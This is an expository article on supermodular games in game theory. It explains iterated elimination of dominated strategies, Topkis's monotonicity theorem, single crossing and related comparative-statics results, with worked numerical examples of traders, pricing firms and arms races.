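# Supermodular games: why low strategies are dominated and when iterated dominance leaves one equilibrium

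## What is a supermodular game, and what does it mean to eliminate a strategy?

A supermodular game is one in which each player's options can be ordered from low to high, and each player gains more from moving up when the others move up. Firms selling rival products often play such a game when they set prices, because a firm gains more from raising its price when its rivals' higher prices have sent it customers. Game theorists value these games because they can sometimes work out the outcome just by ruling out what a rational player would never do.

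A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A strategy profile is a combination of one strategy per player, and each payoff function assigns a number to every profile. Players want a higher payoff and choose without seeing what the others choose.

### A game with two traders

Suppose two traders each choose how hard to search for business, at effort 0, 1 or 2. A trader who chooses effort x when the other chooses y receives the payoff u(x, y) = 2x + 2xy − x². The term 2x is the gain from searching regardless of what the other trader does, 2xy is the value of finding each other, and x² is the cost of the effort.

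| Own effort | Other's effort 0 | Other's effort 1 | Other's effort 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against given choices by the others. In this example, the best response to effort 0 is effort 1, and the best response to any higher effort is effort 2. If several strategies tie, the lowest is called the smallest best response.

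Choosing a single effort level is a pure strategy. A trader who tosses a coin to choose between efforts 1 and 2 is playing a mixed strategy. Its payoff is the average of the payoffs from those two efforts, which is 0.5 against effort 0, 3.5 against effort 1 and 6.5 against effort 2.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing alone. John Nash defined it for any number of players in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). The traders' game has one equilibrium, in which both traders choose effort 2.

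Equilibrium requires each player to predict the others' choices correctly, which is a stronger assumption than dominance requires. The central paper on supermodular games, *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990), pointed out that strangers who play a game without precedent have little reason to hold correct expectations.

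### Striking strategies out

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a strictly higher payoff against every profile of opponents' strategies still under consideration. In the table, effort 1 strictly dominates effort 0 because it yields 1, 3 or 5, while effort 0 always yields 0. A trader can see that effort 0 is a mistake without predicting the other trader's effort.

Effort 2 only weakly dominates effort 0. It gives a higher payoff than effort 0 when the other trader chooses 1 or 2, but the same payoff when the other chooses 0. Weak dominance is a less compelling reason to eliminate a strategy, because a trader who is certain that the other will choose 0 loses nothing by choosing 0 over 2. The order in which weakly dominated strategies are eliminated can also affect which strategies remain. The arguments that follow use strict dominance unless otherwise stated.

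Effort 1 was the best response to an idle partner, but once effort 0 is eliminated, a trader who knows that the other is rational no longer expects an idle partner. Against the remaining efforts, effort 1 yields 3 or 5 and effort 2 yields 4 or 8, so effort 2 now strictly dominates effort 1. This repeated removal is called iterated elimination. Strategies that survive every round are serially undominated. A game is dominance solvable if only one strategy per player survives, as in the traders' game, where only effort 2 survives.

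Each round of elimination assumes more about what the traders believe. Removing effort 0 requires only that a trader be rational, and removing effort 1 also requires the trader to believe that the other is rational. In a larger game, a third round would require a belief about what the other trader believes. An elimination that takes fifty rounds may therefore predict real players' choices poorly, even though every step is valid.

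Most treatments let a mixed strategy dominate a pure one. Suppose one strategy yields 10 or 0, depending on what the opponent does, a second yields 0 or 10 in the same two cases, and a third yields 4 in both. Neither of the first two beats the third in both cases, but a coin toss between them averages 5 in each, so it dominates the third. Milgrom and Roberts allow only pure strategies to dominate when they define the serially undominated set. The usual procedure therefore deletes every strategy that theirs does, and can delete more.

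A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about opponents who themselves play rationalizable strategies. Strategies meet this definition if they belong to a collection of sets, one for each player, in which every strategy maximises its player's expected payoff under some probability distribution over the strategies in the other players' sets. Bernheim and Pearce introduced the concept separately in 1984. Since a strictly dominated strategy is not a best response to any belief, every rationalizable strategy is serially undominated. So is every strategy that players use with positive probability in a Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, or in a correlated equilibrium, where players may tie their choices to related private signals.

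### Order and complementarity

Elimination works the same way on strategies with no order, such as rock, paper and scissors, so nothing so far has depended on effort 2 being higher than effort 1. Supermodular games add an order on each player's strategies and a condition on how payoffs change along that order.

Each player's lowest available strategy in this order is labeled 0, even if it isn't the number zero. For any one player, the zero profile is the one in which every opponent plays their lowest strategy. For example, in a pricing game where no firm may sell below its unit cost, the zero profile has every rival pricing at cost.

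The condition on payoffs is increasing differences: the gain from moving to a higher own strategy never falls when opponents' strategies rise. In symbols, whenever x′ ≥ x and y′ ≥ y,

u(x′, y′) − u(x, y′) ≥ u(x′, y) − u(x, y).

When a trader goes from effort 1 to effort 2, their payoff changes by −1 if the other trader is idle, +1 if the other plays 1 and +3 if the other plays 2. Going from 0 to 1 adds 1, 3 and 5 in the same three cases. Both sequences rise with the other trader's effort, so the condition holds.

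When payoffs are smooth and strategies vary continuously, derivatives give a quicker test for increasing differences. The gain from a small rise in x is the derivative ∂u/∂x, and increasing differences means that this derivative does not fall as y rises, or equivalently that the cross-partial derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is nonnegative everywhere. If effort can take any value between 0 and 2, the traders' payoff has ∂u/∂x = 2 + 2y − 2x and a cross-partial of 2. The test does not restrict the second derivative in x alone, so costs may curve either way, and returns to a player's own effort may increase or diminish.

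Increasing differences also doesn't determine whether a player benefits when the others raise their strategies. Milgrom and Roberts model an arms race in which a country with arms x facing a rival with arms y receives B(x − y) − C(x), where C is the cost of arms and B is the benefit of being ahead. B is concave, so it flattens as the lead grows. Take B(z) = 10z − z² for leads z between −5 and 5. When the rival goes from 1 unit to 2, an unarmed country is worse off, because its benefit drops from −11 to −24, but it has more reason to arm, because its gain from acquiring a first unit, before cost, rises from 11 to 13.

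### Strategies with several parts

When a strategy has several components, two strategies need not be comparable. Suppose a trader chooses hours of search and units of advertising. The plan (3, 1), with three hours and one unit, is neither higher nor lower than (1, 2). Their join takes the larger number in each component, giving (3, 2), and their meet takes the smaller, giving (1, 1). A strategy set is a lattice if it contains the join and the meet of any two of its members.

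The lattice requirement rules out some ordinary situations. If hours and advertising come out of a shared budget of four units, the trader can choose (3, 1) or (1, 2), but not their join, (3, 2). Yildiz (2024), in the MIT lecture slides *Supermodular Games*, describes the requirement as complementarity in the constraints, alongside complementarity in the payoffs. A lattice is complete if every nonempty collection of its members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in the set. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a complete lattice. Without the ends, they still form a lattice, but it has no lowest member, so a player with that strategy set would have no strategy to label 0.

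A payoff is supermodular in a player's own strategy if, for any two strategies, the payoffs at their join and meet add up to at least as much as the payoffs at the strategies themselves. If the trader's payoff is hours times advertising, the join and meet bring 6 + 1 = 7, while the original plans bring 3 + 2 = 5. Going from one hour to three adds 4 when advertising is at 2 but only 2 when it is at 1, so hours and advertising complement each other, just as the two traders' efforts do.

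Supermodularity in a player's own strategy matters for interaction between players because it prevents the parts of that strategy from working against each other. Suppose that a rival's effort makes longer hours more valuable to the trader, but that more hours reduce the benefit of extra advertising, and vice versa. The trader might then respond to a more active rival with longer hours and less advertising, which is not a higher strategy in the componentwise order.

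When a strategy is a single number, supermodularity in a player's own strategy always holds, so only increasing differences matters. The join of two numbers is the larger one and the meet is the smaller one, so both sides of the inequality contain the same two payoffs.

### The full definition

Milgrom and Roberts call a game supermodular if it meets four conditions for every player:

1. The player's strategy set is a complete lattice.
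2. Payoffs have a finite ceiling and behave well at limits. As the player's own strategy climbs or descends towards a limit, the payoff cannot approach a level that the limit strategy fails to reach. As the opponents' strategies do so, the payoff converges to its value at the limit.
3. The payoff is supermodular in the player's own strategy, with the opponents' held fixed.
4. The payoff has increasing differences in the player's own strategy and the opponents' strategies.

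In a game with finitely many strategies, the second condition holds automatically. If those strategies are also single numbers, the first and third conditions hold too, leaving only increasing differences to check. For smooth games in which each component of a strategy ranges over a closed interval, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) explain in *Strategic complementarity in games*, a survey of the field, that it is enough for each player's payoff to have nonnegative cross-partial derivatives between different components of that player's own strategy, and between any component of it and any component of another player's strategy. None of the conditions requires concave payoffs or convex strategy sets, which equilibrium theory usually assumes.

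Many economic models fit:

- In price competition between differentiated products with linear demand, a rival's price rise increases the marginal profit from raising one's own price.
- In the economist Peter Diamond's model of search for trading partners, a trader's chance of a meeting depends on the trader's own effort multiplied by the effort of the others.
- In the arms race, each country's return to a further weapon increases with the other's arsenal.

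Whether a game is supermodular can depend on how the analyst orders the strategies. Suppose two firms choose quantities in Cournot competition, where the market price falls with total output. More output from one firm makes further output less profitable for the other, which is the opposite of complementarity. But if the analyst reverses the order for one firm, so that a lower quantity counts as a higher strategy, the cross-partials change sign and the game becomes supermodular. Yildiz notes that this fails with more than two firms. At least two of them must have their quantities ordered in the same direction, and the cross-partials between those two remain negative.

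Vives and Vravosinos conclude that an analyst who may choose the order on strategies after finding the equilibria can present most games as games of strategic complementarities, so that classification alone supports few predictions. The theory is informative when the analyst chooses the order first and the payoffs satisfy the conditions under it.

### Where the theory came from

The mathematics began in operations research with Donald Topkis's *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (1978), which gave general conditions under which the solution of an optimisation problem rises with a parameter. (Minimising a submodular function is the same as maximising its negative, which is supermodular.) In 1979 Topkis applied the idea to games, treating the opponents' strategies as the parameter, and proved that the games he studied have a largest and a smallest pure equilibrium. In 1985 the economists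 Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, working on oligopoly, coined the term "strategic complements" for strategies such that each player's best response rises when the others' strategies rise. The term describes best responses, whereas increasing differences is a property of payoffs that helps make best responses rise. Xavier Vives combined the two lines of work in a 1985 working paper and a 1990 article, which applied lattice methods to economic games and showed that when players keep responding to one another's last move, their strategies rise or fall steadily to an equilibrium from suitable starting points.

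Earlier results mostly concerned equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts connected the subject to dominance by proving that the smallest serially undominated strategies form an equilibrium, as do the largest. They also noticed that their proofs depended only on the ranking of payoffs, which let them include games that become supermodular after a transformation such as taking logarithms. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, made this reliance on rank explicit and found a necessary and sufficient condition for solutions to rise with a parameter. Part of that condition is single crossing, which is weaker than increasing differences. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, showed that the 1994 conditions can be relaxed considerably when one compares only two solution sets.

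Elimination does not always get as far as it did with the two traders. If we remove the part of each trader's income that does not depend on the other's effort, the payoff becomes 2xy − x². The cross-partial is still 2, so the game is still supermodular. But each trader's best response is now to match the other's effort, whether that is 0, 1 or 2. All three matching profiles are therefore equilibria, and no strategy is dominated. Elimination solved the original game in two rounds but removes nothing from this one, even though both games have the same complementarity.

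## When does the best choice rise as others' choices rise?

In both versions of the traders' game, a trader's best response never falls when the other trader searches harder. As the other's effort rises from 0 to 1 to 2, the best response is 1, 2, 2 in the first version and 0, 1, 2 in the second. Increasing differences guarantee that the best response never falls, and the elimination of low strategies depends on this property.

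Each player chooses x to maximise u(x, y), taking the profile of opponents' strategies y as given. The same reasoning applies outside games, where y might be the tax rate a firm faces or the weather a farmer faces. Economists call the study of how optimal choices respond to a parameter comparative statics. Monotone comparative statics concerns only whether the choice rises or falls, which takes far fewer assumptions to determine than the size of the change.

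### What calculus requires

Suppose a trader can choose any effort between 0 and 2 and receives 2x + 2xy − x². At an optimum inside that range, the marginal payoff 2 + 2y − 2x is zero, so the best response is x = 1 + y. More generally, write b(y) for the best response and use subscripts for partial derivatives. The condition uₓ(b(y), y) = 0 holds at every y, and differentiating it with respect to y gives

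b′(y) = −uₓᵧ / uₓₓ.

If the payoff is strictly concave in x, the denominator is negative, so the best response rises when the cross-partial is positive. For the trader, the slope is −2/(−2) = 1.

This is the implicit-function method. It assumes that an optimum exists for every y, that the payoff is twice continuously differentiable and strictly concave in x, and that the optimum lies strictly inside the range of choices (Sarver 2023, *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*). The trader's problem violates the last assumption. When y exceeds 1, the formula x = 1 + y gives an effort above the maximum of 2, so the best response stays at 2. If effort comes in whole units, the payoff can't be differentiated with respect to effort.

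A fixed cost causes a different problem because it can make the best response jump. Suppose a trader must pay 2 to open for business. For y up to 1, the best positive effort is still 1 + y, but it now yields (1 + y)² − 2, while staying closed yields 0. The trader therefore stays closed until y reaches √2 − 1, about 0.41, and then jumps to an effort of about 1.41. The best response still rises with y, but it has no derivative at the jump, where there are two best responses.

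Requiring concavity can also add assumptions that don't affect the answer. Sarver considers a monopolist whose costs depend on a parameter. The cross-partial of profit involves only the cost function, but using the formula also requires restricting the shape of demand. Using the formula without concavity can mislead, because it gives the opposite sign where uₓₓ is positive. A point with zero marginal payoff and positive uₓₓ is a local minimum, so the player would never choose it.

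### Comparing sets of best responses

Without concavity, ties are common, so "the best response rises" has to be a statement about sets of best responses. In the second version of the traders' game, the payoff is 2xy − x² and the possible efforts are 0, 1 and 2. Efforts 0 and 1 tie for best against a partner who tosses a coin between 0 and 1, while efforts 1 and 2 tie against one who tosses a coin between 1 and 2. The set {1, 2} seems higher than {0, 1}, even though they overlap.

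In the strong set order, a set B is higher than a set A if, for every a in A and every b in B, the larger of a and b belongs to B and the smaller belongs to A. This condition holds automatically unless a is larger than b, in which case both numbers must belong to both sets.

Yildiz gives an example with more overlap. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} is higher than {0, 1, 2, 3}. Although 3 from the lower set exceeds 1 from the higher set, both numbers are in both sets. But {1, 2, 3, 4} is not higher than {−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5}, because 1.5 from the second set exceeds 1 from the first, and the first set does not contain 1.5. The strong set order therefore requires more than a higher minimum and a higher maximum.

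The condition implies that neither the smallest nor the largest member falls from A to B. Let a be the smallest member of A and b the smallest member of B. The smaller of a and b belongs to A, so it cannot be below a, and therefore b is at least a. The same argument works for the largest members. It does not work for arbitrary members, since a player who breaks ties carelessly could choose 3 from {0, 1, 2, 3} and then 1 from {1, 2, 3, 4}.

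### Topkis's monotonicity theorem

If a strategy is a single number and u has increasing differences, then by Topkis's theorem the set of best responses rises in the strong set order whenever y rises. Topkis proved a more general version in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*. The proof for single numbers uses three inequalities. Let y′ ≥ y, let x be a best response to y, and let z be a best response to y′. If x ≤ z, there is nothing to prove, so suppose x > z.

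1. u(x, y) − u(z, y) ≥ 0, because x is a best response to y.
2. u(x, y′) − u(z, y′) ≥ u(x, y) − u(z, y), by increasing differences, since x is higher than z.
3. u(x, y′) − u(z, y′) ≤ 0, because z is a best response to y′.

The difference in step 1 is at least zero. The difference in step 3 is at least as large but at most zero, so both differences are zero. This means x and z do equally well against y, and equally well against y′. Each strategy is therefore a best response to both y and y′, as the strong set order requires.

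The proof doesn't use derivatives, concavity or any assumption about where the optimum lies, so it covers whole units of effort, the cap at 2 and the fixed cost. If the gain from a higher strategy strictly rises with y, step 2 becomes a strict inequality and contradicts the other two steps. Then x > z is impossible, so the chosen best response never falls as y rises, however ties are broken.

### Strategies with several components

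Increasing differences are not enough when a strategy has several components. Let a trader choose hours h and advertising a against a rival's effort y. In an example from Sarver, with the variables renamed, the payoff is

3yh + (2 + y)a − (h + a)² − h² − a².

Each unit rise in y increases the marginal return to hours by 3 and the marginal return to advertising by 1, so the payoff has increasing differences. But the optimal level of advertising falls as y rises, because the term (h + a)² makes hours and advertising substitutes, with a cross-partial of −2. For y between 2/5 and 4, the optimum is h = (5y − 2)/6 and a = (4 − y)/6. When y goes from 1 to 2, hours rise from 0.5 to 1.33 and advertising falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

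Sarver interprets the change as an adjustment by two managers, one for each component, who respond to each other's previous decision. They start at 0.5 for both hours and advertising, and the rise in y leads them to choose 1.25 for hours and 0.75 for advertising. Each then responds to the other's increase by cutting back, to 1.125 and 0.375. The next round takes them up to about 1.31 and 0.44, and the process settles at 1.33 and 0.33. The first response raises both components, but the later ones include both decreases and increases, and their net effect is to lower advertising.

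Supermodularity in the player's own strategy rules this out. Amir and Rietzke describe a direct and an indirect effect, one for each condition. Complementarity with the parameter produces the direct effect: when the parameter rises, each component rises if the others stay fixed. Complementarity among the components produces the indirect effect, in which those increases reinforce one another.

Topkis's general theorem assumes that the strategy set is a lattice and that the payoff is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in x and y. The set of best responses then rises in the strong set order, with the join and meet in place of the larger and smaller number. Write x ∨ z for the join and x ∧ z for the meet, and let x and z be best responses to y and y′ as before. Then

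0 ≤ u(x, y) − u(x ∧ z, y) ≤ u(x ∨ z, y) − u(z, y) ≤ u(x ∨ z, y′) − u(z, y′) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because x is a best response to y, and the last because z is a best response to y′. The second follows from rearranging the supermodularity condition. The third follows from increasing differences, since x ∨ z is at least as high as z. All the differences must therefore be zero, so x ∧ z is a best response to y and x ∨ z is a best response to y′. The lattice assumption ensures that both are available to the player.

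The proof makes no assumption about how one opponent's strategy affects the value of another's. If y lists the efforts of two rivals, those efforts may be complements or substitutes in this player's payoff, since the player controls neither.

Supermodularity also ensures that there is a smallest and a largest best response when there are finitely many strategies, or when the payoff is continuous on a closed and bounded set. For example, if (3, 1) and (1, 2) are both best responses, neither is smaller than the other, but the theorem with y′ = y shows that their meet (1, 1) and join (3, 2) are also best responses. To find the smallest best response, we take, for each component, a best response with the lowest value of that component, and form the meet of them all. To find the largest, we take best responses with the highest values and form their join.

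The smallest and largest best responses therefore exist, and both rise or stay the same whenever any opponent's strategy rises. The trader at maximum effort, for example, stays there.

### Only the ranking matters

A player's best response depends only on how the strategies rank by payoff. If all payoffs are positive, squaring them or taking their logarithms changes no choice, but it can create or remove increasing differences. This suggests that a condition on rankings alone should be enough, and Shannon and Milgrom gave one.

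Their first condition is single crossing, which replaces increasing differences. Whenever x′ > x and y′ > y,

u(x′, y) ≥ u(x, y) implies u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′),

and the same implication holds with strict inequalities on both sides. For a fixed pair of strategies, the gain from choosing the higher one may go from negative to positive as y rises, but it never goes back.

The second condition, quasisupermodularity, replaces supermodularity in the player's own strategy. For any strategies x and z, with y held fixed,

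u(x) ≥ u(x ∧ z) implies u(x ∨ z) ≥ u(z),

again with a matching implication for strict inequalities. Take x = (3, 1) and z = (1, 2), where the first number is hours and the second is advertising. The condition says that if three hours are at least as good as one hour when advertising is at 1, they are still at least as good when advertising is at 2. For strategies that are single numbers, the condition always holds.

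A price-setting firm's profit can satisfy single crossing without having increasing differences. Sarver uses the demand function p^(−α), where p is the price and α is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If demand is 1,000 times that and the unit cost is 1, profit is 1000p^(−α)(p − 1). The rows below go from the most elastic demand to the least, so the parameter −α rises from row to row.

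| Elasticity α | Profit at price 2 | Profit at price 3 | Gain from the higher price | Best price overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 8 | −23 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 125 | 74 | −51 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 250 | 222 | −28 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 354 | 385 | +31 | 3.00 |

The gain from charging 3 instead of 2 first falls from −23 to −51, so profit does not have increasing differences. But the gain changes sign only once, from negative to positive, and the best price keeps rising down the table. The logarithm of profit does have increasing differences in p and −α, which guarantees single crossing for every pair of prices above cost.

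### The equivalence theorem and its menus

Shannon and Milgrom's theorem concerns a player who may face different menus, where a menu is a set S of available strategies. Let X be a lattice of strategies and let the parameter y come from any partially ordered set. The theorem states that the following are equivalent:

- For all y′ ≥ y and all menus S and S′ in X with S′ higher than S in the strong set order, the set of best choices from S′ at y′ is higher, in the strong set order, than the set of best choices from S at y.
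- The payoff u is quasisupermodular in x and satisfies single crossing in x and y.

The first statement applies to a menu that stays the same while y rises only if the menu is at least as high as itself in the strong set order, which means that it contains the join and meet of any two of its members. When strategies are single numbers, every menu meets this condition. When strategies have several components, a menu containing only (3, 1) and (1, 2) does not meet it, because the join (3, 2) and the meet (1, 1) are missing, but any menu made up of one strategy and a higher one does.

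The theorem therefore covers menus with only two options. In the first version of the traders' game, suppose a trader may choose only effort 0 or effort 2. Against an idle partner, both yield 0. Against effort 1, effort 2 yields 4 and effort 0 still yields 0. This menu leaves out effort 1, the best response to an idle partner in the full game, but the comparison between the remaining two still shifts toward the higher effort as the partner's effort rises. The strict half of single crossing, starting from the zero profile, makes low strategies strictly dominated.

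Two-option menus also explain why the theorem holds in both directions. Single crossing has two parts, and both follow from monotonicity when the player can choose only x or a higher strategy x′. If x′ is at least as good as x at y, it is among the best choices there, so by monotonicity it must also be among the best choices at y′. If x′ is strictly better at y, then x is not a best choice there, and by monotonicity it cannot become one at y′.

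Comparing choices from two menus shows in the same way that monotonicity implies quasisupermodularity. Let the first menu contain (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the second (1, 2) and (3, 2). The second menu is higher because it has more advertising. If the player is willing to choose three hours from the first menu, monotonicity implies that the player is also willing to choose three hours from the second.

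### Where the ranking condition is fragile

Single crossing can fail when the player faces an additional cost or benefit. Suppose the firm in the table receives a subsidy of 30 for each unit of price it charges. Its gain from charging 3 instead of 2 becomes +7 at an elasticity of 5 and −21 at an elasticity of 3. If it could charge only those two prices, the firm would now lower its price from 3 to 2 as demand became less elastic. Sarver proves that single crossing continues to hold under every charge or subsidy proportional to x if and only if the original payoff has increasing differences.

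Uncertainty causes a similar problem. Suppose the firm is equally likely to be in either of two markets. As the parameter rises, the gain from the higher price goes from −23 to −51 in one market and stays at +30 in the other. Each gain satisfies single crossing on its own, but the average violates it by going from +3.5 to −10.5. *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (2025) excludes such cases by requiring that, where one component is a loss and another a gain, the ratio of the loss's size to the gain must not increase with the parameter. Here it increases from 23/30 to 51/30.

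Increasing differences avoid this problem, because if each gain never falls as others' choices rise, the average gain never falls either. This matters in games because players usually do not know exactly what their opponents will do. Single crossing guarantees monotone responses to known profiles, but a further argument is needed for responses to beliefs.

### Giving up menus with gaps

Single crossing is necessary because of two-option menus, so a theory that leaves them out can use a weaker condition. Quah and Strulovici's *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (2009) develops such a theory for strategies that are single numbers. It considers only interval menus, which contain every available strategy between any two of their members.

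One of their examples is a firm that chooses production capacity, at 0.2 per unit, and sells its output at a price of 1. In one state, demand is 10 units and production costs 0.1 per unit. In the other, demand is 12 and production costs 0.7. In both states, profit rises with capacity until capacity meets demand and then falls, so the best capacity rises from 10 to 12 when demand does. But a capacity of 20 earns more profit than a capacity of 6 when demand is 10 (5 versus 4.2) and less when demand is 12 (−0.4 versus 0.6), which violates single crossing.

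The violation involves two capacities on opposite sides of the peak. The interval dominance order places no condition on such pairs. It requires the two single-crossing implications only for pairs x′ > x in which x′ yields at least as high a payoff, at the lower parameter value, as every available strategy between x and x′. Capacities 6 and 20 don't meet this condition, because capacity 10 lies between them and yields 7, more than capacity 20 does.

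Quah and Strulovici prove that this condition is enough for the best choices from every interval menu to rise in the strong set order. The proof follows Topkis's but also uses the fact that the menu is an interval. If x is a best choice at y and z < x is a best choice at y′, every strategy between z and x is on the menu, so x does at least as well as each of them at y and the condition applies. The condition is also necessary if the payoff at the higher parameter value reaches a maximum on every closed interval.

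Differentiable payoffs allow a simple check for interval dominance. Let f be the payoff at the lower parameter value and g the payoff at the higher one. Interval dominance holds if g′(x) ≥ α(x)f′(x) for some positive function α that never falls as x rises. If α is constant, single crossing also holds.

The check applies to a decision about when to end a project whose cash flow alternates between profits and losses. The total discounted return has a local peak each time the cash flow turns from positive to negative, so it is not concave. A lower discount rate leaves the dates of those peaks unchanged, but it multiplies the slope of the return by a factor that grows with time. The best date to stop therefore moves later or stays the same.

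The interval dominance order does not guarantee monotonicity on menus with gaps. A firm that could build only a plant of size 6 or one of size 20 would choose the larger plant when demand is 10 and the smaller one when demand is 12. This doesn't matter in problems where the feasible choices always form an interval. In *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022), for example, a sender deciding how much information to reveal can choose anything between revealing nothing and revealing everything. The order also ensures that a strategy that is best on the whole menu remains at least as good as any lower one when others' choices rise, since no strategy between them had a higher payoff.

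### Comparing two situations, and doing without lattices

Amir and Rietzke relax quasisupermodularity instead. Their result for two situations relies on a third payoff function between the original two, with single crossing holding from the lower function to the middle one and from the middle one to the upper one. Only the middle function has to be quasisupermodular.

Suppose a firm chooses output and research spending under either a tax or a subsidy. Its payoff is F + tf, where F is its payoff with no policy, t is negative for a tax and positive for a subsidy, and f rises with both choices. If F is quasisupermodular, the firm's best choices are higher under the subsidy than under the tax, with the no-policy choices in between. Output and research may be substitutes in f, which the 1994 conditions would not generally allow. However, comparing the two policies does not show whether choices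 rise steadily as t moves from one to the other.

*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019, revised March 2026) replaces the lattice assumption with a pseudo lattice, in which two strategies may have several minimal upper bounds instead of a single join. One of its examples contains the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Both (2, 1) and (1, 2) are above (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither is above the other. Any finite set of strategies with a largest and a smallest member is a pseudo lattice.

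Shannon and Milgrom's equivalence extends to pseudo lattices. The single crossing condition is unchanged, but quasisupermodularity must hold for every choice of minimal upper bound and maximal lower bound. The set order is weaker, because for any pair made of one choice from each set, it requires only that some minimal upper bound of the pair belong to the higher set and some maximal lower bound to the lower set.

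Mixed strategies are the main reason for wanting this. A mixed strategy is a lottery over strategies, and one lottery ranks above another under first-order stochastic dominance if it gives at least as high an average for every function that never falls as strategies rise. Moving up in this order amounts to moving probability from lower strategies to higher ones. If a strategy has two components, the lotteries need not form a lattice under this order, even when the strategies do.

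Dropping the lattice assumption does not recover every earlier result. Che and colleagues give a player two components, each 0 or 1, with payoffs of 2 at (0, 0) and (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1), and 1 at (1, 1). This payoff is supermodular. Moving up from an even lottery between (0, 0) and (0, 1) to one between (0, 0) and (1, 1) raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.5. But the corresponding upward move, from an even lottery between (1, 0) and (0, 1) to one between (0, 1) and (1, 1), lowers the average payoff from 1 to 0.5. The generalised quasisupermodularity condition therefore fails, and best choices need not rise on every menu of lotteries.

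If the payoff is supermodular in the player's own strategy and has increasing differences, then under mild continuity conditions a player who can choose any pure strategy or any lottery over pure strategies has a smallest and a largest best response to any belief about the opponents. Both are pure strategies, and both rise when the belief shifts towards higher profiles in the sense of stochastic dominance.

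The set of all best responses, including mixed ones, rises only in the weak set order. Set A is higher than set B in this order if, for every member of B, A has a member at least as high, and, for every member of A, B has a member at least as low. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} is higher than {−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5} in the weak set order, but not in the strong set order.

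## Why is every strategy below the best response to zero strictly dominated?

If a player's best responses never fall as the others move up, a strategy below the smallest best response to the zero profile is not a best response to any profile the player knows the others will play. Strict dominance is a stronger condition, because a single alternative has to do better against every profile. Increasing differences guarantee that the smallest best response to the zero profile does so.

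### The proof from increasing differences

Suppose strategies are single numbers. Let 0 be the zero profile, b a player's smallest best response to it, x any strategy below b, and y any profile of opponents' strategies.

1. u(b, 0) − u(x, 0) > 0. Since b is a best response to 0, x cannot do better, and since b is the smallest best response, x cannot do equally well.
2. u(b, y) − u(x, y) ≥ u(b, 0) − u(x, 0), by increasing differences, since b is higher than x and every profile y is at least as high as 0.

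The gain from playing b instead of x is therefore positive against every y, so b strictly dominates x. This is the simplest case of the lemma that begins Milgrom and Roberts's proof of their main theorem.

For example, suppose two players each choose an effort between 0 and 4, and player i receives xᵢ(1 + xⱼ/2) − xᵢ²/2 when player i chooses xᵢ and the other player chooses xⱼ. Player i's marginal payoff is 1 + xⱼ/2 − xᵢ, so the best response to xⱼ is 1 + xⱼ/2, and the best response to zero is b = 1.

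| Own effort | Other's effort 0 | Other's effort 2 | Other's effort 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Moving from 0.5 to 1 raises the payoff by 0.125 + 0.25xⱼ, which is positive even when the other player chooses zero effort, where the gain is smallest. Effort 1 is also better than any lower effort against an opponent at 4, even though effort 3 would then yield 4.5 instead of 2.5.

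Replacing any x below 1 with 1 raises a player's payoff by (1 − x)²/2 + (1 − x)xⱼ/2. This gain can be very small, even though x is strictly dominated. At x = 0.9 the gain is 0.005 + 0.05xⱼ, so a player who chooses 0.9 against an opponent who chooses 0 loses only 0.005.

The proof uses only one player's payoffs, so it holds whatever the opponents' payoffs are and whether or not they are rational. The player also doesn't need to predict what they will do. Because b gives a higher payoff than x against every profile of opponents' strategies, it gives a higher expected payoff under any belief about those strategies, including beliefs in which the opponents' choices are correlated.

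In *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information*, van Sloun (2025) studies two firms that set prices while unsure of each other's costs. A firm with unit cost θ that charges p while its rival charges q earns (p − θ)(a − p + q), where a measures the size of the market. Let a be 10 and θ be 2, and suppose that neither firm can charge less than 2. The best response to q is (12 + q)/2, which is 7 when the rival charges the minimum of 2. A price of 7 therefore strictly dominates every lower price, and the firm can work this out without knowing its rival's cost. Charging 7 instead of 5, for instance, adds 2q, or at least 4, to profit.

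The proof also uses increasing differences only to compare each profile with the zero profile. Suppose the gain from moving up is 1 when the opponent exerts no effort, 5 at effort 1 and 2 at effort 2. The drop from 5 to 2 violates increasing differences, but the higher strategy still dominates the lower one because all three gains are positive. The full condition matters in later rounds, when elimination has raised the lowest profile and the other profiles have to be compared with that one instead of zero.

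### The proof from two-option menus

The same result follows from the theory of monotone choice. Removing all of the player's strategies except x and b doesn't change the payoffs from x or b, so it doesn't change whether b dominates x.

From the menu {x, b}, only b is optimal at the zero profile. Topkis's theorem applies to any menu of single numbers, so the set of best choices from {x, b} at any higher profile y must be at least as high as {b} in the strong set order. If x were a best choice at y, the smaller of x and b, which is x, would also have to be a best choice at zero. It is not, so b is the only best choice at y. Therefore b gives a strictly higher payoff than x against every profile.

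Strict dominance by b is therefore a comparative-statics result about a choice between two options, b and a lower strategy. This version of the proof uses only the ranking of payoffs, so it works under Shannon and Milgrom's single crossing condition as well as under increasing differences. It also covers payoffs whose logarithms have increasing differences.

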